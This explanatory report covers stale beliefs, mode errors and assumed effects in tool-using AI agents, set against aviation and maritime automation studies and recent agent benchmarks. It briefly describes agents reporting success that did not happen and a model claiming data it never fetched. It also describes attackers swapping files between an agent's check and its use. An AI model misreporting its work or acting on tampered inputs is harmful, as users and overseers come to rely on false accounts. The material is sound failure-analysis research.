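# Mode confusion and outdated beliefs in tool-using AI agents: how they arise and how to prevent them

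## What mode errors and stale beliefs are

A mode error is an action that would be right if the system were in the state the actor assumes, but is wrong in the state it is actually in. A stale belief is one that was true when somebody checked it but has since become false. Both cause problems for people who work with machines and for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a calendar lookup or a booking form, and reading the results. Here, an agent's "belief" means a statement about the world that its next action relies on, and doesn't imply an inner life.

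### An appointment that moves

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a taxi to her mother's physiotherapy session on Thursday. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines her request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the resulting text to the model. The text the model can read at a given step is its context. The model responds with a request to look up the appointment. At 9:02 the harness runs the lookup and adds the result, "Thursday, 10:00, clinic A", to the end of the context.

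The model now reads the longer context and requests another tool call, then another. It compares two taxi firms and finds the mother's address. At 9:07 a receptionist moves the session to clinic B, across town, and saves the record, but the agent isn't notified. At 9:11 the model requests a taxi to clinic A, the harness passes the request on, and the taxi firm returns a confirmation number. The model tells the user that the transport is arranged, and the loop ends. The taxi is booked to the wrong clinic, even though no tool returned an error and the agent read every result correctly.

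*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either calls a tool or writes a final message. After a tool call, the harness appends the output and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. In an agent built this way, the line about clinic A that was in the context at 9:02 is still there, unchanged, at 9:11. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version made from the old text, without checking whether anything has changed in the world.

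Codex does announce some changes. When the working directory or the permission settings change in mid-conversation, the harness adds a message with the new values. It can do this because it controls those settings. A clinic's database is another matter, and the receptionist's edit is a silent change: no message about it reaches the agent. (Usage varies, incidentally. Bolin applies the word "agent" to the harness, whereas Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) keeps "harness" for the scaffolding around the model, including the loop, the tools and the management of context.)

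The nine minutes between reading the location and booking the taxi are the check-use gap. Security engineers have long called this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to language model agents, with a benchmark of 66 user tasks. It defines the problem as occurring when an agent validates something outside itself, such as a file or a reply from another program, and something modifies it before the agent uses it. The paper focuses on attackers, who might swap a configuration file during the gap, but the gap can also cause errors when nobody means harm, as with the receptionist and the taxi.

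Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a test close to this example. A booking portal first displays a session's location. A later request from the agent triggers an unannounced change to the stored location, and the agent then has to confirm a booking. With nothing extra on the confirmation page, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks. The location must change after the agent sees the old value, because otherwise nothing the agent had seen would be stale and a failure would need another explanation.

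A stale belief does more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), which deals with agents that keep memories between tasks, notes that a stale answer is outdated text, while a stale action can send a payment to the wrong person. A user can question the text before acting on it, but she can question the payment only after the money has gone.

### Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

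The clinic moved, but the taxi firm's booking tool still worked as the agent assumed. With modes, the problem is in the tool. *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, by the programmer Larry Tesler, repeats his 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the user interface that lasts for some time, is not tied to any one object, and only determines how the system interprets what the user enters. Stanford University's *Modes* (2001) gives the everyday example of a flashlight with a single button. Pressing the button turns the light on or off depending on its current state, so the owner cannot tell what the next press will do while the flashlight is in a backpack.

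Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition. An interface is modal with respect to a gesture, he wrote, when the user's attention is not on the interface's current state and the interface will respond to the gesture in one of several ways depending on that state (quoted in *Modes*, a page of DePaul University course notes). By this definition the flashlight is not modal for someone who is watching the bulb, whereas by Tesler's it has modes whether or not anyone is looking at it.

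Neither definition fits an agent perfectly. Tesler's last clause is too narrow because it excludes a company's live customer database, which does more than interpret commands. Yet whether a database is live or a test copy is the mode question that matters most to an agent with permission to delete records. It is better to define a mode more loosely, as a condition of a system that changes what the same command does. Raskin's point about attention is still useful, although a language model has no gaze to follow. The closest thing a builder can inspect is whether the context contains a current statement of the mode, and even that doesn't prove the model took it in. Kadu and colleagues note the same limit in their own records, which can show that a page reached the model but not that the model understood it.

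*Categorization of Action Slips*, by the psychologist Donald Norman (1981), classifies mode errors as a type of slip, an action that a person performs without intending it. Norman examined roughly 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection. He took the name "mode error" from text editors that had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the means of undoing the deletion. Another example is turning the starter of a car whose engine is already running, which Norman lists under repeated steps but says could equally be classed as a mode error.

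In Norman's scheme, a person who makes a mode error has a sensible intention and properly carries out an act that would achieve it in the situation they believe they are in, but they are mistaken about the situation. In a description error, the person knows the situation but specifies the act too loosely, and so might put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. The distinction also applies to agents. A reviewer who reads only the command can catch a loosely specified one, such as a deletion that names no folder. The reviewer can't catch a mode error this way, because "Delete all orders from March" reads the same whether the agent is connected to test data or to the real orders.

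*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "automation surprise", following a 1997 paper by Sarter, Woods and Billings, for situations in which an aircraft's automatic systems do something the crew did not expect, or fail to do something it did expect. What the crew thinks the automation is set up to do no longer matches what it is doing. A pilot's mode error can cause this mismatch, and so can an indirect mode change, in which the system switches by itself because of its internal logic or sensor readings. Woods and Sarter found, in work that included simulator studies, that crews mostly noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the target altitude without levelling off, and seldom from the displays. Drivers can experience a mild version with adaptive cruise control. The car slows behind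 a lorry, the driver turns off onto an exit road, and with the lorry no longer in front, the car speeds up towards the motorway speed the driver set half an hour earlier.

An agent can experience such a surprise or cause one, because it operates tools that may change mode on their own and is itself automation that its user relies on. In the taxi example, the user is surprised on Thursday morning.

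### Four errors that look alike in a log

Suppose the mother misses her session, but the agent's log ends with a confirmed booking and a cheerful message. At least four different sequences of events could have led to that ending.

| Error | What happened | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale belief | The agent read "clinic A" at 9:02, and the session moved at 9:07 | The clinic's edit history has a change between the reading and the booking |
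| Assumed effect | The agent learned of the move in time and asked the taxi firm to change the destination; the firm's system replied "OK" and stored nothing | Reading the booking back gives clinic A |
| Mode error | The session never moved, but the taxi firm's system was in test mode, which issues confirmation numbers and sends no cars | The system's setting at 9:11 |
| Hallucination | The agent never opened the appointment and wrote "clinic A" regardless | No tool result or user message in the log contains clinic A |

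Of these, only the hallucination can be identified from the agent's log alone. Identifying the others requires evidence from outside the log, so Kadu and colleagues archive the change to the record, the text delivered to the model and the final commit as separate events. For the same reason, they score the task from the stored booking instead of the agent's closing report. This report covers stale beliefs, assumed effects and mode errors, but not hallucination, which has its own large literature and calls for different remedies.

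An assumed effect and a mode error can both involve a success message when no taxi has been sent. In a mode error, the test system is working as its owner intended when it sends no car, whereas a system that drops a change of destination has failed, and the agent's belief that the change went through is an assumed effect. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test suite for tool-using agents, calls this failure a "silent no-op", in which the tool returns success but nothing in the outside system changes. It lists silent no-ops and fabricated observations as separate faults for future tests. Its evidence for fabricated observations includes a bug report about a model that claimed to have data without having called the tool.

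Stale beliefs and mode errors can coincide. An agent may read at the start of a task that it is connected to the test database, and a colleague may then switch the connection to the live one. The agent's belief about the mode is now stale, and its next deletion is a mode error. Other mode errors involve no change, because the agent assumed the wrong mode from the start and never checked.

Authors disagree about whether some of these errors count as hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its past actions or its observations. In one of the paper's cases, an agent is messaging colleagues about their passwords and tries to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's. The click fails and the page still shows Mike's chat, but the agent proceeds as if it had switched and sends Mark's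 information to Mike. The paper counts this as hallucination because the screen showed that the chat had not changed. In the table above, it is an assumed effect, because the agent was wrong about what its own click had done. Both descriptions are correct, but it is more useful for a builder to ask whether the tool's reply would have revealed the failure to an agent that read it.

A purely stale belief would not count as a hallucination under their definition. The agent that booked the taxi to clinic A was faithful to its context, but the context was out of date. A checker that compares each action with the text the agent has read would pass the booking. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses the word much more broadly, for fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work, which would include most of the cases in the table. A definition that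 broad hides a practical difference between invention and stale beliefs. Tying an agent more closely to its sources helps against invention, but it doesn't help when a source has changed since the agent read it.

### Why a correct check gives no guarantee later

The stale case has a simple formal shape. Write s(t) for the state of the outside world at time t, and h(t) for everything the agent has observed and done up to then. *EvoBelief* (2026), a paper on agents that maintain explicit models of their surroundings, draws the same line between an environment's state and the agent's history. Let P be the proposition the action depends on, here "Thursday's session is at clinic A". The agent checks P at t₀. Its action commits, meaning that it takes lasting effect, at a later time t₁. Then:

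- P is true in s(t₀);
- P is false in s(t₁);
- the action is safe only if P is true in s(t₁).

The action is therefore unsafe. Its safety depends only on whether P is true at t₁, but the check showed that P was true at t₀. To conclude that P is still true at t₁, the agent must also assume that nothing made it false in between. The check cannot confirm this, because a reading taken at 9:02 cannot record something that happens at 9:07.

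A more intelligent model would still have this problem. Two mornings could be identical except that on one of them the receptionist moves the session. If none of the agent's tool calls after 9:02 involves the appointment, h(9:11) is the same text on both mornings. A model that receives the same text chooses among its possible actions with the same probabilities, so it is as likely to book clinic A on the morning when that is wrong as on the morning when it is right. Careful reasoning might lead the model to check the appointment again or hold off booking, but neither reasoning about the text it already has nor searching that text for contradictions can tell it which morning it is. *When Nothing Announces the Change* makes the same point about stored memories, where internal consistency checks pass vacuously because the change never entered the memory.

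The third condition uses "only if" because P may hold at 9:11 and the booking may still fail, for instance because the taxi firm's system is in test mode. P states what the action requires, which can stay true even when the record changes. In the second workflow that Kadu and colleagues tested, an agent approves insurance claims, and the right amount is either the claim minus the deductible or the policy's current limit, whichever is smaller. For a claim of 900 with a deductible of 100, the agent might read a limit of 1,000 and plan to approve 800. If the limit then drops to 850, the right amount is still 800, so the change is harmless. If it drops to 600, approving 800 overpays by 200. The proposition to test is therefore that the limit is at least 800.

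Reading the fact again shortens the gap without closing it. A second lookup at 9:10 leaves one minute in which the receptionist can still move the session. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) notes that long tasks make the problem worse, because stored beliefs become outdated while the agent works through its plan, and it then has to decide which of them to verify and when. The most basic advice in GCVE's *CWE-367 Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is not to check before use at all. The entry acknowledges that dropping the check leaves the underlying flaw in place, but says it limits the "false sense of security" that the check gives. An agent can hardly follow this advice literally, since without the lookup it would not know where to send the taxi. It can, however, use the lookup to form a plan and leave the guarantee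 to a test that the outside system runs as part of the commit itself.

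## What studies of pilots and ships' officers found

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Her officers believed she was 17 miles from there, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, and the only faulty equipment was an antenna cable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces how the officers relied on a wrong position for some 33 hours while plotting it every hour.

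### How the Royal Majesty lost her position

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the ship's two position receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other using Loran-C, an older system of radio stations on land. Their positions agreed to within about a mile, which was normal so far from the American coast. The GPS signal first dropped out at 12:52, because the antenna cable was coming away from its connector. From about 13:12 until the end of the voyage, the GPS receiver had no valid satellite data.

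The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as it was designed to do, and estimated the ship's position from her last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off her track. The error reached 17 miles over 33 hours, which averaged roughly half a mile an hour.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR" next to the coordinates. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot, made by another company, did not read that marking. Its designers had assumed that a GPS receiver without a signal would send blank fields or an unchanging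 position. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates, and the main console looked the same as before.

Here a mode changed without a command and made an earlier belief outdated. The belief that the position came from satellites was true when the navigator compared the receivers at 12:30 but false by 13:12.

### Checks that shared a source

The officers did check their position, but most of their checks drew on the receiver that had failed.

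| Check | Source of the information | Why it did not expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly position on the paper chart | GPS receiver | It copied the receiver's estimate |
| Ship's position on the radar map | GPS receiver, through the autopilot | It displayed the same estimate |
| Position alarm | GPS receiver and the autopilot's own estimate | Both used the same compass and speed readings |
| First buoy of the shipping lane | A real radar echo | The officer identified the buoy by the GPS position |
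| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | The officers did not compare it properly with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | Echo from the seabed | It was still at its harbour setting of zero |

The position alarm sounded when the GPS receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate were more than 200 metres apart. While the receiver had a satellite signal, its position was independent evidence of where the ship was, so a large difference meant trouble. Once the receiver had switched modes, it also used dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions then agreed however far the ship had drifted from them, so the alarm could not detect the drift.

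On earlier voyages the GPS signal had sometimes failed for a few minutes, and when it did, the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The crew therefore took the alarm's silence as a sign that the signal was working. The NTSB concluded that the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of looking for SOL and DR. All of them testified that they had not seen those letters on this voyage, although they knew what the letters meant.

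The buoy misled the chief officer even though it was evidence from outside the ship. At about 18:45 he saw a radar echo at the time, distance and bearing he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, and the captain did not ask whether he had actually seen it.

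The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. The lookouts reported high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged both reports and did nothing. By then he was using the GPS position to judge other evidence, even though that evidence should have made him doubt the GPS.

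Checking the Loran-C receiver would have revealed the position error. After the grounding it showed the ship's true position, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the buoy he passed at 19:20, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. Had the depth alarm been at its usual setting of 3 metres, it might also have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

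### What pilots knew about their automation

Two years before the grounding investigation began, Sarter and Woods (1993) reported similar trouble among airline pilots in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while the other six were finishing their conversion training. The researchers chose situations for the flight from problems collected in an earlier survey and from watching pilots in training.

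Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual situations or predicting what the automation would do next. One of these tasks was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting it when they described what they would do, and three of them realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly. Of the four who got it right, one was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

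The pilots were describing what they would do, and they may have acted differently with the throttles moving under their hands. Two said they would hold the throttles back by force, but Sarter and Woods doubted that someone who did not understand the autothrottle would anticipate the need. Their other results also suggest that the pilots lacked knowledge, since only five could predict both of the main mode indications during the takeoff run.

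Some errors were closer to the assumed effect described in the previous section. Pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to engage the mode that would make the aircraft follow it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less with rare situations, which pilots seldom have to work through in ordinary flying. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of a gap in their own knowledge.

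### Not looking, and looking without understanding

Late in the same simulated flight, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the glideslope marker vanished from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking directly at the display. (The experimenters did not time this precisely.) This was partly because the disappearance of a symbol is easy to overlook, but the episode also shows that displaying information in front of people may not be enough to make them notice it.

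A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois studied where pilots look during flight. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described the design of the study, which he worked on with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The team tracked their eyes, recorded how they handled the flight, and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards. At three points the experimenters replaced a correct mode indication with a false one to see whether the pilot would notice.

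The pilots watched basic flight values far more than the mode indications. They often failed to verify that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they noticed the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that made the automation's state hard to see and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

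The design helps to distinguish a pilot who didn't look at a false indication from one who looked but didn't understand it. If a pilot looks at the indication and carries on as before, the knowledge test may show whether he or she understands that mode. Eye tracking alone can't show whether the pilot was aware of the indication. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can also be aware of information without having looked straight at it. The paper therefore recommends additional measures, such as operators' reports and control movements.

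The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The officers on the Royal Majesty read coordinates every hour from the same screen that showed SOL and DR. They knew what the letters meant, so a loud alarm that somebody had to switch off would probably have been enough, and the NTSB recommended one. The same alarm would do little for a pilot who notices a mode indication but does not know how the aircraft flies in that mode.

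### Changes that nobody commanded

In early automated systems, the mode changed only when the operator did something, and losing track of it mattered only if the operator then gave a wrong command. Sarter and Woods point out that newer systems can change mode by themselves, so an operator can make a mode error just by failing to step in.

Such changes have several causes. The aircraft may reach a programmed altitude and level off. A safety limit may also trigger a change. If a 737 pilot demands too steep a climb, the system drops the requested climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. In a two-person crew, the other pilot may have changed the setting. The changes that are hardest to foresee are side effects of a pilot's command.

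Sarter and Woods illustrate this last case with the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation maintains speed by pitching the nose down, regardless of any programmed altitude limits. One of at least three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude after the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the previous target and begun levelling off. In their account, the pilot did this without realising the aircraft was that close, so he had no reason to expect a new mode and may not have watched for one. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

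Pilots can hardly be expected to discover every such combination by experience, but the design specifies the rules that produce them, so a computer can search those rules.

### Searching for disagreements between pilot and machine

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a method in which the analyst writes two small models. One lists the machine's modes and the events that change them, and the other describes what a reasonable operator would believe after the same events. A program runs the models side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any after which they disagree. Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search model checking.

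Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which switched on "altitude capture", a setting that stops the climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode and switched off the capture setting, which had served its purpose. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, now with no upper limit. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

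To model this, let M be the autopilot's mode, C whether the capture setting is on, and B whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The aircraft will stop if C is on or if M is the levelling-off mode. The models agree as long as

B = (C or M = levelling off).

The pilot's model is simple. Switching capture on makes B true, and B stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot switches capture off. The search then finds this sequence:

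| Event | Mode M | Capture C | Will it stop? | Pilot's belief B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | Off | No | No |
| Pilot switches capture on | Climb | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climb | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

In the third row, the pilot doesn't know that C has changed, but he is still right about what the aircraft will do. His simplified picture fails only when he adjusts the climb rate at the wrong moment. Rushby's program found the sequence in 0.24 seconds. It had only 16 combinations of four modes and two yes-or-no values to check, though similar tools routinely check tens of millions in hardware design.

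The search also found problems in proposed repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same flaw by hand and proposed keeping the capture setting on until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby modelled that change, the program found a new disagreement. Pressing the altitude-hold button now cancelled the capture setting, but the pilot's model still showed it as on. He reversed that part of the repair, and the program found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling-off, the setting turned off but the aircraft still levelled off. The program stopped finding disagreements only after he made the capture button inactive in that phase.

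He then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at random, and a light that showed whether capture was on. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action led to a surprise. But the model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single step, which leaves out the check-use gap. The result is therefore weaker support for reading the mode just before acting than it seems. The captain in the simulator made his adjustment a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anybody to have read a display and reconsidered.

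The method also relies on an informed guess about the pilot's mental model, drawn for example from training material, and Rushby says he doesn't know whether his version of the autopilot matches the real one. The search can show that a design allows an error, but not how often people make it. The method has still proved useful outside aviation. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a specification for a system operated by a driver and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for an unambiguous interface.

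### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first among the probable causes of the grounding. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this sort of explanation in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. The explanation can become circular: the officers missed the error because they were complacent, and the evidence of their complacency is that they missed the error. Such explanations are hard to disprove and fit almost any accident.

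The Royal Majesty case supports the objection. Her officers had depended on the same GPS receiver for about three years, mostly without trouble. If the cable had held, the same conduct would have passed for normal work. "Overreliance" also gives a designer little to act on. Knowing that the position alarm compared two estimates derived from the same inputs is more useful, because a designer can test that claim and rebuild the alarm. The NTSB does explain all this at length in its full report, and it also lists the design of the bridge system among the causes.

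Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that these concepts are scientific, since many experiments support them and they can be measured and refuted. Situation awareness, for instance, is distinct from performance. An experimenter can ask an operator what is happening and compare the answer with the true state of the system, whether or not the operator goes on to make a mistake. Researchers can likewise study complacency through how people monitor automation and how well they detect its failures. If a state can be measured before anything goes wrong and predicts who will miss a failure, it is more than a new name for the failure.

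Both sides can be right about different uses of the same word. The reply works for laboratory studies, where somebody has measured the operator's state, but it gives much less support to an accident report that infers that state from the accident. Even careful measurement may show that the problem is more specific than its label. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 crews and suggested that what investigators call "inadequate" monitoring may be two pilots watching the same instruments at the same time. Those pilots need to divide the instruments between them rather than be told to pay more attention.

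The same caution applies to AI agents. If an agent sends a taxi to the wrong clinic, calling the model overconfident explains little. A reviewer can check a more specific explanation against the log, such as that the newest reading of the address was nine minutes old and no later tool result mentioned the address.

### What carries over to AI agents

The findings about information transfer best to AI agents because they don't depend on human psychology. An agent that checks its plan against its own earlier notes is like an officer who checks a ship's GPS by plotting its positions on a chart, since neither check can reveal an error in the source. A second agent reviewing the plan has the same weakness if it receives only the first agent's notes. An independent check has to use the clinic's records, or at least something that would change if the appointment moved.

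Agents also face uncommanded mode changes, since their tools can switch behaviour when a login expires or a colleague changes a setting. Rushby's suggestion to compare an operator's manual with the system it describes also applies to agents, whose nearest equivalent to a manual is the written description of their tools. A builder could model what that description implies and search for sequences in which the real tool behaves differently.

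Findings about attention need more care when applied to agents. People tire and get bored on a long watch, so an experiment on their vigilance is not evidence about a language model. People's senses also keep giving them information they didn't ask for. The second officer's lookouts told him about the lights and the water, and a pilot may hear the engines change or see the ground in the wrong place. An agent has no peripheral vision, so when it requests taxi prices, it learns nothing about the clinic.

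A similar distinction between not looking and not understanding applies to agents. The log shows whether the current mode was in the agent's context, but not whether the model took it into account. One way to test this is to rerun the step with a different mode in the text and see whether the action changes, much as the cockpit experimenters planted false indications.

Agents differ from pilots and ships' officers most in memory. Rushby's forgetful pilot starts with a correct belief and loses it while the machine stays the same. An agent's old reading stays in its context word for word, as the line about clinic A did, and nothing shows whether it is a second or an hour old unless the harness adds the time. Adapting Rushby's model to an agent would mean keeping the belief fixed and letting the machine's state change. The context also gives investigators an exact record of which readings the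 agent received and in what order, an advantage over those who questioned the chief officer about his Loran-C comparisons.

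## Why language model agents do not check again

The agent that booked a taxi to clinic A at 9:11 still had its lookup tool and could have reread the appointment before booking. Researchers have offered several explanations for why agents skip such checks. The model may not track that time has passed, it may continue with a plan it has already made, or it may read the new information and fail to use it. A builder needs to know which explanation applies, because adding a clock won't help an agent that has read the new address but not acted on it.

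### No sense of elapsed time

An agent's context shows the order of its readings but not their age, unless the harness adds timestamps. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), a model learns from its training data how long tasks take people, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates text.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied how elapsed time affects an agent's decision to call a tool again. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from airline baggage rules to intensive-care monitors. In each conversation, an assistant has already fetched some information with a tool, and the user's last message asks something that the old result could answer. Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last message.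 The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for a stock market, and three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules.

At least five people judged each version. They chose between a direct answer and a new tool call, with a weaker "leaning" option on either side. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, on which the judges' average fell close to one end of the scale. They then gave each model an alignment score:

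A = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP counts cases where people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and FN counts cases where they wanted one but the model answered directly. TN counts cases where people preferred a direct answer and got one, and FP counts cases where they preferred a direct answer but the model called the tool. The first fraction is the share of wanted checks that the model made, and the second is the share of unwanted checks that it avoided.

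A model that calls the tool with probability p regardless of the situation makes a share p of the wanted checks and avoids a share 1 − p of the unwanted ones. Its score is the average of these two shares, ½ × [p + (1 − p)], which is 50% for any p. Always checking therefore scores the same as never checking. A model that made 70% of the wanted checks and avoided 60% of the unwanted ones would score 65%.

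None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. They were all from 2025 or earlier and included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation are then the same text. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people thought the old answer was good enough.

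When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did not improve, and the rest gained no more than four percentage points. Difficulty with subtracting dates therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests that they seldom considered time. A timestamp appeared in at most about 3% of their reasoning traces, and a word such as "time", "date" or "hour" in 9% to 16%, though a model might use a timestamp without mentioning it. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. They may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of elapsed time.

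A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time and possible changes in the environment had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 of the settings, then tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so the training carried over to new subjects.

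*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can manage their own running time, takes TicToc as evidence that access to the time is not enough. That seems right, but the alignment score measures agreement with human judges, and the dataset does not show that any fact had changed. Some of the tool calls the judges did not want may reflect a more cautious policy than theirs, which would be reasonable in a hospital.

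In a later experiment, *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, multiple-choice questions whose right answers depend on elapsed time. One kind asks whether to reuse a stored result or fetch a new one. If the result is valid for a period T and a time τ has passed, the right answer is to reuse it while τ < T and otherwise to fetch a new one. The researchers fed τ into the model's internal calculations as a number, without writing it in the prompt, and trained a small set of added parameters to use it.

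| Model | Elapsed time it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 37.3% |
| Untrained | Correct, in the text | 37.4% |
| Trained on the numerical channel | Correct | 93.1% |
| Trained on the numerical channel | None | 55.1% |
| Trained on the numerical channel | Taken from another question | 33.2% |
| Trained on timestamps in the text | Correct, in the text | 98.9% |

The untrained model did no better with a timestamp, which fits the TicToc results. After training, its answers depended on the time supplied. When a wrong time pointed to a different answer choice, the model picked it about nine times out of ten. But what it learned was fairly narrow, as its accuracy was 51% on questions about when a usage quota resets, which it had seen in training only in combination with other conditions. Siavoshian and colleagues also point out that ordinary code applies a simple expiry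 rule more reliably.

Some newer models do check a clock when they need the date. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users returned to an old conversation after a break and asked for advice, and the agent had a clock tool available. Four models that expose their reasoning, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, called the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the request left out the date, but in only 30 of 168 when the date was already given. A fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called it once in 42 responses. For the first four, at least, the lack of a clock can't fully explain their later mistakes.

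### Persisting with a plan

An agent may continue what it was doing even when it has information that things can change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which something disrupts the agent's plan midway. Each task runs in a small simulated system, and a change takes effect when a preset condition is met. For example, a hotel booking may time out, or a reserved vehicle may move to another depot. The researchers kept a task only if the change made the original plan fail, for example by making a tool return an error. In 30 of the tasks, no solution remained, and the correct response was to tell the user so.

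The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 followed with 34.5%, and the strongest open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 32.2%. On the hardest solvable tasks, where one disruption can cause others, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 24% of the time. Hui and colleagues also gave three models up to eight attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, but the best of the three still solved less than 50%.

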